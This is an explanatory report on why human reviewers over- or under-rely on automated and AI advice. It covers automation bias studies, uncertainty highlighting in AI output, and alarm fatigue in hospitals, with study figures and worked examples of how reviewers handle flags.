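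After a wrong first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end on the better colour than players in the misaligned group. That fits the theory, but the groups also saw different cards, which may explain the difference instead of alignment. The fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same misleading kind of cards as the misaligned group, but with a realigned score. Realignment cut the largest reversal from 20 points to 12 and made players only about 2 points more likely to choose the better colour. The theoretical limit can't explain the 15-point difference either, because the best result possible for someone who trusts higher scores more was nearly the same in every group.

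Alignment may matter more for learning. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how much a person loses, compared with the best possible rule, while learning from *T* decisions with full feedback. If people have |*H*| levels of confidence and the AI has |*B*|, the loss in the worst case grows at least as fast as

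$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot|B|\cdot T}$$

With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of

$$\sqrt{|H|\cdot T\log T}$$

Without alignment, a reviewer who has four levels of confidence in her own judgment and sees an AI confidence score with 11 values has to learn about 44 combinations separately. With alignment, she needs only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence, no matter how many values the AI score has. Using a coarser score also reduces the number of combinations.

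### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. According to Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had the monitoring aid, which missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students beforehand that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

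Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (errors of omission), compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Overrating the aid doesn't explain these errors, because students thought on average that it was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. Students with the aid still handled more events correctly overall than those without it, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7.

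Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three patients. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

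The 14-point difference is an average over all six patients. If the errors affected only the three patients they concerned, the loss on those three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger drops in accuracy. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

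Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate automation bias if the cases with wrong advice are also harder. This also applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct AI advice and 40% with incorrect advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing people's diagnoses from X-rays before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong.

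### Experts who give good advice too little weight

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment gave too much weight to their own reading, and radiologists can do the same. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

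The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve them, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The average effect of the AI's predictions combined gains and losses. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed the diagnoses of those who were confident.

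Agarwal and colleagues show that a reviewer whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, though less than she could. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray she read.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 70%. The AI also gives 70%, based on the same shadow. Because both estimates rest on the same evidence, the chance is still about 70%. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and gets 84%. If she gives the AI half weight by using the square root of its odds, she gets 78%, which is still too high. She can therefore give the AI less weight than independent evidence would deserve and still end up with a less accurate estimate than she had before seeing it.

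### Both failures in the same people

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in one study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 exam-style questions each. After answering a question, the physicians saw the answer and citations of an AI called CORA, judged whether the citations supported its answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

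When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). Physicians therefore missed more correct answers by rejecting good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17), although the paper's title stresses false reliance. The study's figures imply that CORA alone would have scored 87.5%. Giving up a correct diagnosis may, however, be worse for a patient than failing to correct a wrong one.

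The citations worked much like a confidence score with two levels:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were right to treat apparent support from a citation as a good sign, but they gave it too much weight. In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support it and 67% of the time when none did, yet physicians mostly ignored it when it lacked that support. The figures on holding firm come from only 48 cases.

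### What decides which failure occurs

Whether reviewers appear to give a confidence score the right weight depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who sided with the AI in two thirds of all disagreements, regardless of the evidence, would seem too trusting in an experiment full of wrong advice and too skeptical in one where the advice was nearly always right. The trial in Pakistan put errors into half of one group's cases, and the mammography experiment put them into 30% of its later cases. Both rates are far above the 2% in the running example, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice but not how often a reviewer would encounter it.

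For a given error rate, the displayed confidence strongly affects whether people accept an output. High confidence or an apparently supportive citation leads them to accept wrong outputs, and low confidence leads them to reject right ones. Reviewers are therefore most prone to automation bias on confident errors and to under-reliance on the many flagged outputs that are correct.

The mammography figures suggest that experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong advice. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. But they may defer even when checking is easy, as in Skitka's study, where students needed only to look at a gauge.

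A sense of responsibility may help. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots in simulated flights. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly, so perhaps careful pilots just feel more accountable.

### Awareness as a legal duty

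Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It has no matching requirement about under-reliance. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this and the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

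Awareness alone probably won't achieve much. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. That limits the value of such training for an overseer, who has to notice confident errors unprompted. The physicians' course in Pakistan and the warnings in Li and colleagues' second experiment didn't solve the problem either.

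## What happens when one output carries many signals?

A single confidence score is not much help with a long output. If a model drafts a 1,000-word briefing for the civil servant and scores it at 70%, she knows something may be wrong but not where to look. Many systems therefore mark individual words, lines or claims, usually with a coloured background. She then has to decide which marks to follow up and how carefully to read everything else.

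Marking single words brings back the problem of low base rates. Suppose five of the 1,000 words are wrong, and the system marks 80% of the wrong words and 10% of the good ones, as in the running example. She sees about 104 marked words, four of which are wrong. Now suppose the system marks whole sentences at the same rates, and the five errors fall in five of the briefing's 50 sentences. She sees eight or nine marked sentences, four of which contain an error. She has to search each marked sentence for the error, but she has much less reason to dismiss the marks as noise. In practice, the rates would probably differ between words and sentences.

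### How a system chooses what to mark

The cheapest method uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculated the uncertainty of a word made of *n* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ* as

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

This measure doesn't distinguish between a choice of wording and doubt about the facts. Suppose a bill was defeated, and a model gives a probability of 25% each to writing that it "failed", "fell", "collapsed" or "died". Whichever word the model writes gets an uncertainty of 75%, although all four are true and mean the same thing. If the model also writes the wrong year for the vote but gives it a probability of 95%, the year gets an uncertainty of 5% and isn't marked.

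The other methods for scoring a whole answer can also score single claims or steps, with much the same weaknesses. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a predictor that marks doubtful passages, warns that comparing several answers does little to reveal a false claim that the model repeats every time.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested how much it matters which tokens are highlighted. They gave 30 programmers three short, faulty Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and allowed ten minutes to correct each one. Each programmer had one program without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that a programmer would probably change. To choose the tokens for the last condition, the researchers had six other people correct each program beforehand and highlighted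 whatever at least four of them changed. Across the three programs, the two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by people without highlights | – | 77% | 54% |

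Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones, but only marginally faster than with none. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. Highlighting improbable tokens barely affected whether people changed them, probably because it marked correct code, such as the words "class", "if" and "return" in one program. The edit-based method marked only one character in that program, a stray "0" that needed to be deleted. One participant ignored the probability-based highlights completely because they were so frequent.

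The edit-based highlights were close to a best case, because other people had already corrected the same three programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. The experiment therefore shows how useful better highlights would be, but not that a developer can produce them.

### Do accurate marks help?

Even marks made by people may help less than one would expect. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Another 18 professionals helped prepare the materials or judge the results. The translators worked with one of four displays, three people per display in each language:

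- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its word probabilities varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off

No display made translators consistently faster, and differences between individual translators affected speed more than the display did. Sarti and colleagues also compared translators' speed with highlights to their speed in later work without them. With highlights, two thirds were slower on biomedical abstracts, some taking twice as long, and two thirds were faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. This may be because translators stop to look up doubtful medical terms but can quickly fix awkward phrases in posts.

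Quality ratings differed little between the displays. But the researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, for example by changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences". Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors. Most translators nevertheless said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several complained the marked words often weren't mistakes.

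That complaint would apply to the human-made highlights too. Translators changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch, partly because a highlight covers a whole word when only its ending may need changing. Competent translators also disagree about what needs changing, so one translator's correction can look like a false alarm to another.

Marks helped more in an experiment where people had a definite fact to check and an easy way to check it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had 120 people use an AI search tool to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. For some of them, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the last of three pairs of cars, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement in red. Among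 people who saw no colours, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who also saw green marks on high-confidence measurements.

The colours helped mainly by getting people to ask again. Of those who saw colours and included the whole comparison in their first query, 15 out of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the third pair, compared with 5 out of 24 on the second pair, where the tool was usually right. Without colours, only 2 out of 19 followed up on either pair. About half the people who saw colours still didn't follow up on the third pair, even though the conditions suited the colours unusually well. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on the third pair, so red was a good sign of an error and asking again would usually correct it.

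### Does the number of marks matter?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the number of marks. The comparison of red marks alone with red and green marks comes closest. Both groups saw the same text, and any measurement that wasn't red had a probability above 50%, so the green marks added no information for someone who knew the rule. But with about 40 people in each group, a difference between 53% and 58% could easily be chance. The answers also contained only a handful of measurements, so the result is weak evidence about long reports. Colour schemes with more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests, but that finding is about the number of levels rather than the number of marks.

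Sarti and colleagues found that translators took longer over passages with more highlighted text, though those passages may have been harder. The researchers left out documents with more than 30% of their words highlighted, to avoid overwhelming the translators, so their results don't cover denser highlighting. Clinicians accept fewer reminders as the number of reminders grows. Readers may react to highlights the same way, although a highlight is less of an interruption than a reminder.

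Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty signals at three levels of detail. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning in a diagram, or red shading on improbable words. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no signal. People who saw a score for each step clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

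Marking doubtful words made people agree more, perhaps because most of the words in a wrong answer are quite probable, so an answer with a few shaded words can look mostly safe. Villavicencio and colleagues likewise suggest that shading single words reassures people locally, and that people use scores for each step as a substitute for checking elsewhere. These explanations are plausible but unproven, since the groups differed in how the uncertainty was calculated and displayed as well as in how finely the text was marked.

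Highlights that show support instead of doubt can also reassure people too much. In *HoT* (2025), the AI highlighted the facts from the question that its answer relied on. People checked answers about 15 seconds faster with these highlights, but they recognised only 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.

Showing a few ranked signals seems more promising than labelling everything. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people long AI-written texts containing factual errors and let them check five statements in each. In one version, every sentence had a label for low, medium or high support. In the other, the system listed doubtful points in order of priority (12 of them, by one participant's count), explained how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it. People wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on correct statements with the list, compared with 1.75 with the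 labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29.

People inspected about as many passages with the list as with the labels (10 and 12 on average), so the list saved checks by directing them to the right passages. The list also came with explanations, which probably helped along with the smaller number of marks. Once people had chosen what to check, they were not significantly better at judging whether it was right with the list (72.5% correct) than with the labels (62.5%).

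The marks that helped most in these experiments pointed to a specific claim or piece of code that was probably wrong and that people could check or fix quickly. Shading every improbable word doesn't reliably point to likely errors or to things people can quickly check or fix, and people may also dislike it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of getting people to rely on language models appropriately, and uncertainty highlighting was the only one that participants rated significantly lower than no intervention in every category.

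### Errors in the unmarked text

*SpanUQ* warns that a reader who sees a few highlighted claims may assume somebody has checked the rest. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, six of the 18 participants worried that the marks interrupted their reading or distracted them from other text, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully.

Something similar happens when an AI points out problems in code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without a review to start from. They kept 89% of the issues the AI raised and focused on the places it mentioned. The AI's reviews led them to report more trivial issues but did little to help them find serious ones.

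It is less clear whether highlights make people neglect unmarked text. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, programmers with edit-based highlights left 87% of the unmarked tokens unedited, while those without highlights left 79% of all tokens unedited. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 79% includes the faulty tokens that the highlights would have marked. Without those tokens, the paper's averages imply a figure of about 87% for people without highlights too, so the highlights don't seem to have reduced editing elsewhere.

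For the translators, the effect went in opposite directions in the two languages. The figures that Sarti and colleagues report make it possible to work out how much of the unmarked text people changed, and how much of the same text their colleagues changed without highlights:

| Language | Unmarked text changed by translators with highlights | Same text changed by translators without highlights |
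|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 6–8% | 11–12% |
| Italian | 8–14% | 3–4% |

The Dutch figures fit the idea that highlights draw attention away from other text, but the Italian figures contradict it. Each language had three translators per display, so both results could reflect individual habits. Fewer changes aren't necessarily a loss, since some changes are a matter of taste. But these professionals clearly kept reading the unmarked text, where they made between 47% and 79% of their changes, depending on the language and the type of highlight. Some said they had given up on the highlights and checked every sentence because the highlights missed errors.

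How much neglect a reviewer can afford depends on how many of the errors the marks cover. Suppose she finds half of all errors when nothing is marked, and 80% of the marked errors when the system adds marks. If the marks cover a share *m* of the errors and she finds a share *u* of the unmarked ones, she finds in total

$$0.8\,m + u\,(1-m)$$

If the marks cover 60% of the errors, she finds more errors with them than without them as long as she still catches more than 5% of the unmarked ones. If they cover only 30%, she has to catch more than 37% of the unmarked ones, so she has to read the unmarked text much more carefully. An organisation can find out whether its marks help overall by planting errors in both marked and unmarked text, then counting how many its reviewers correct with the marks switched on and off.

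## Why do people stop responding to frequent alerts?

Alerts can go on all day, whereas a reviewer deals with the highlights in one document for a few minutes. People who receive many alerts, most of them unimportant, tend to respond to them less often, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care, where bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or breathing crosses a limit.

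*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive-care units in San Francisco over 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one of their alarms about every four minutes, in addition to those from nearby beds.

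Four nurse researchers then judged whether 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms were true or false. They examined the patient's heart tracing from seven angles, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings when available. For example, they called an alarm for a stopped heart false if any of the seven tracings showed a heartbeat or if arterial pressure had not dropped. Pairs of researchers rated the same 300 alarms and agreed on 95%. By these criteria, 88.8% of the alarms were false, so their PPV was about 11%, slightly lower than the 14% in the running example. Nearly half of the alarms came from one patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the tracings. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false.

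Many of the true alarms needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those of a patient whose implanted device corrected the problem by itself. Only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, and under guidelines, shorter episodes don't warrant drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so nurses could not safely ignore this type of alarm. Brief alarms were also common in a Kenyan newborn unit, where 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026).

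Poor alarm settings made the problem worse. One patient in San Francisco had a persistently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Drew and colleagues describe a death, widely reported in 2010, in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. US federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded to the alarms in their own study.

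### Three explanations

"Alarm fatigue" can refer to three different processes. One is overload, where a person has too many alerts or too much other work to sort the important alerts from the rest. Another is desensitisation, where a person responds less and less to an alert because it has become familiar. The third is discounting, where a person has learned that most of the alerts are wrong and gives them less weight. They predict different things and call for different remedies:

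| Explanation | People should respond less when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Many alerts arrive together, or other work is heavy | Send fewer alerts at once, or lighten the other work |
| Desensitisation | They have seen the same alert many times, even if it is usually right | Retire old alerts or change how they look |
| Discounting | A larger share of the alerts are wrong | Make the alerts more accurate, or easier to check |

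Discounting alerts can be reasonable. In the earlier example of a two-minute check, checking saves time only if the chance of error is above 3.3%, so a reviewer does better to skip flags with a PPV of 0.8% but check those with a PPV of 14%. But in intensive care a missed alarm can be fatal, so a nurse should look even if she thinks the alarm is probably false.

A count of ignored alerts doesn't measure fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) makes this point about overrides, the usual term in medical software for dismissed alerts. A clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because she knows of a good reason to make an exception.

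### Reminders in primary care

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation on the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received 1.27 million reminders, for instance to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The reminders are more informative because acceptance of the drug warnings had little room to fall.

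Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, but it is a crude measure of workload, because someone who works two days a week may be rushed on both.

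Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders from the month they were introduced, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients. It probably dropped because more of those patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. But six reminders are not many, and Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

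Discounting could explain most of the 30% figure, so the figure is weaker evidence of overload than it looks. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders at each visit, accepts the one that is useful and ignores the other two. If the software adds a fourth, useless reminder and she behaves exactly as before, her acceptance rate falls by a quarter, from 33% to 25%.

Ancker and colleagues also compared clinicians' averages, so any difference between the clinicians or their patients could account for the result. In the same study, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted *more* reminders, the opposite of what overload would cause. Their acceptance rate was 91% higher for each extra warning. Ancker and colleagues suggest that some unmeasured difference is responsible, such as having patients who take many medicines. If an unmeasured difference can produce an effect that large,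 it could also have produced much of the 30%.

Studies that remove alerts can mislead in the same way. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. If the hospital had retired half of all its alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have fallen by exactly this much even if pharmacists had become no more attentive. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts at random while keeping their quality the same.

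### Recent evidence from hospitals

When alarms become more frequent, staff seem to respond more slowly to the less severe ones first. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. The researchers estimated that 100 additional alarms in an hour would add about 21 seconds to the response to less severe alarms and less than one second to the response to severe ones. This is some evidence that staff had not become numb to alarms in general. However, confirming a severe alarm only means pressing a button at the bedside, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone had assessed the patient or whether the alarm was true.

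Staff tend to blame false alarms. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 69 of 92 Brazilian nurses and nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response, while nine said there were too few staff to respond. This fits discounting better than overload, to the extent that people can judge why they behave as they do. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), German nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked less. If desensitisation were the cause, we would expect those who worked more to report more fatigue, but with only 70 nurses the survey could have missed a modest difference.

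Interviews suggest that all three processes occur. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colours and dismissed it without reading it. Some became careful again after making an error, then slipped back into the habit.

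Many of these doctors felt that they could quickly dismiss familiar alerts without harm. They may be right about most alerts, but out of habit they apply a sensible judgement about a type of alert to each case without checking it. A doctor who recognises drug warnings by their layout will dismiss an important one along with the rest.

Some staff may not know what to do with an alert. One of the Australian doctors said that nobody had explained how to respond, so people did whatever seemed to make sense. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and to 47% afterwards.

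### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the cry-wolf effect of false alarms because researchers can vary how often an alarm is wrong and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms (probability matching), and the other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

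*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, using much the same simulated chemical plant as the studies of graded alarms. Participants again did sums while a light, here only red or green, appeared for each container. In every group, the light turned red for 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between groups, so the red light's PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. As before, participants learned the true figures in advance.

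In the first experiment, nobody could inspect the containers. When the PPV was 70% or 90%, 16 of 21 people repaired the container nearly every time the light turned red. When it was 50% or less, 16 of 35 people ignored more than nine red lights in ten. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

At the lower PPVs, the group averages resembled probability matching largely because they combined people who ignored every red light with people who didn't. Across all five groups, 63% of participants treated nearly every red light the same way, a far larger share than in Bliss's experiment. They had good reason to, because unnecessary repairs and missed bad containers carried the same penalty. When only 10% of red lights were correct, a person who ignored them all made the right decision 90% of the time.

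The number of alarms can't explain this pattern. The detector's error rates imply that the red light came on for about 42 of every 100 containers in the 10% PPV group and about 73 of every 100 in the 90% PPV group. The 90% group saw more alarms, yet responded to nearly all of them.

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check a container. The check always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked nearly all of them, and nobody in the two groups with the least accurate alarms ignored 90% or more of them. Decisions about red lights were right 98% of the time when the PPV was 10% and 87% of the time when it was 90%, because people with the more accurate alarm often acted on it without checking.

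All this checking meant people got less done. In the three groups whose alarms were right at most half the time, people completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Manzey and colleagues then tried to bring the cry-wolf effect back. Making each check take about 14 seconds instead of eight had little effect, but adding a third task had more. With the third task and the eight-second check, people whose alarms had a PPV of 10% ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. At a PPV of 30%, checking was still the most common response. Overload and discounting therefore seem to work together. People tolerate many false alarms until they are too busy, and then they ignore the alarms that are least likely to be true.

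These sessions provide the clearest evidence that people can keep responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, if checking is quick and they have time for it. The sessions were short, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond after months of false alarms.

### What people do when there is no alert

Alert systems also affect what people do between alerts. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert, and "reliance" to mean carrying on without checking when there is no alert. The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

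Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms may reduce both compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent), while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. They had 32 students follow a target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no aid and some had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures, so both were right in 60% of the 80 trials. Students with the false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the misses or with no aid at all. They also followed the target worse than students with the perfect aid even before any alarm had sounded, presumably because they were watching the gauge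 themselves.

Other experiments don't show this spillover. Manzey and colleagues found that people left green lights alone as long as these were rarely wrong, however many red lights were false. Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less when the system gave more false alerts and fewer misses, but did better at their simultaneous flying task. Wickens and Colcombe argue that some extra false alerts are worth having because misses are harmful. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms occurred in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so people may distrust silence as well only when the false alarm rate is extreme.

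For an overseer of AI, reliance means not checking unflagged outputs. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people checked almost no green-lit containers when 2% of these were bad, but about 40% when 7% were bad. When the third task was added, the 7% group checked only about 9%. In the running example, 0.45% of the unflagged outputs are wrong and the reviewer is already very busy, so she would almost certainly check none of them, and would miss the confident errors.

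### How reliable does an aid have to be?

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to help, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. They took 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, scored each by whether the aid significantly improved or worsened performance, and fitted a line to the scores. An aid that was right less than 70% of the time was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

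That figure is uncertain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a partly different set of studies, and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They estimated a break-even point of 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies they analyzed found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, they could not have estimated a break-even point.

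The 70% rule is also almost no use for judging AI flags, because "reliability" here means the share of all events that the aid judges correctly. In the running example, the system flags 160 wrong outputs and leaves 8,820 good ones unflagged, so it is about 90% reliable even though 86% of its flags are false. If it never flagged anything, it would be 98% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It passed their 65% mark when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly not flagged, and failed when they counted none of them.

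A minimum PPV would be more useful to someone designing flags, but Rein and colleagues found no dependable relation between an aid's PPV and how much it helped. In one of the studies they used, by St. John and Manes, a visual search aid with a PPV of only 23% still improved performance a great deal. That was the lowest PPV they could calculate for any aid, so their analysis can't show what happens at 14%.

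### From alarms to AI flags

A reviewer probably discounts AI flags in the same way, because she learns how often they are right by checking them. She may even underestimate how often they are right, because she can check a wrong output and miss the error, whereas a container in the experiments was plainly good or bad once somebody checked it. If she recognises only 60% of the wrong outputs among her 1,140 flags, she will find 96 errors and conclude that 8% of the flags are right, when the true figure is 14%. Checking less carefully makes more of the flags look like false alarms, which gives her less reason to check carefully.

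The encouraging result about checking applies less well here. At eight seconds per flag, she could check all 1,140 flags in about two and a half hours, but at two minutes each she would have to leave most of them unchecked, as the participants did when they had a third task.

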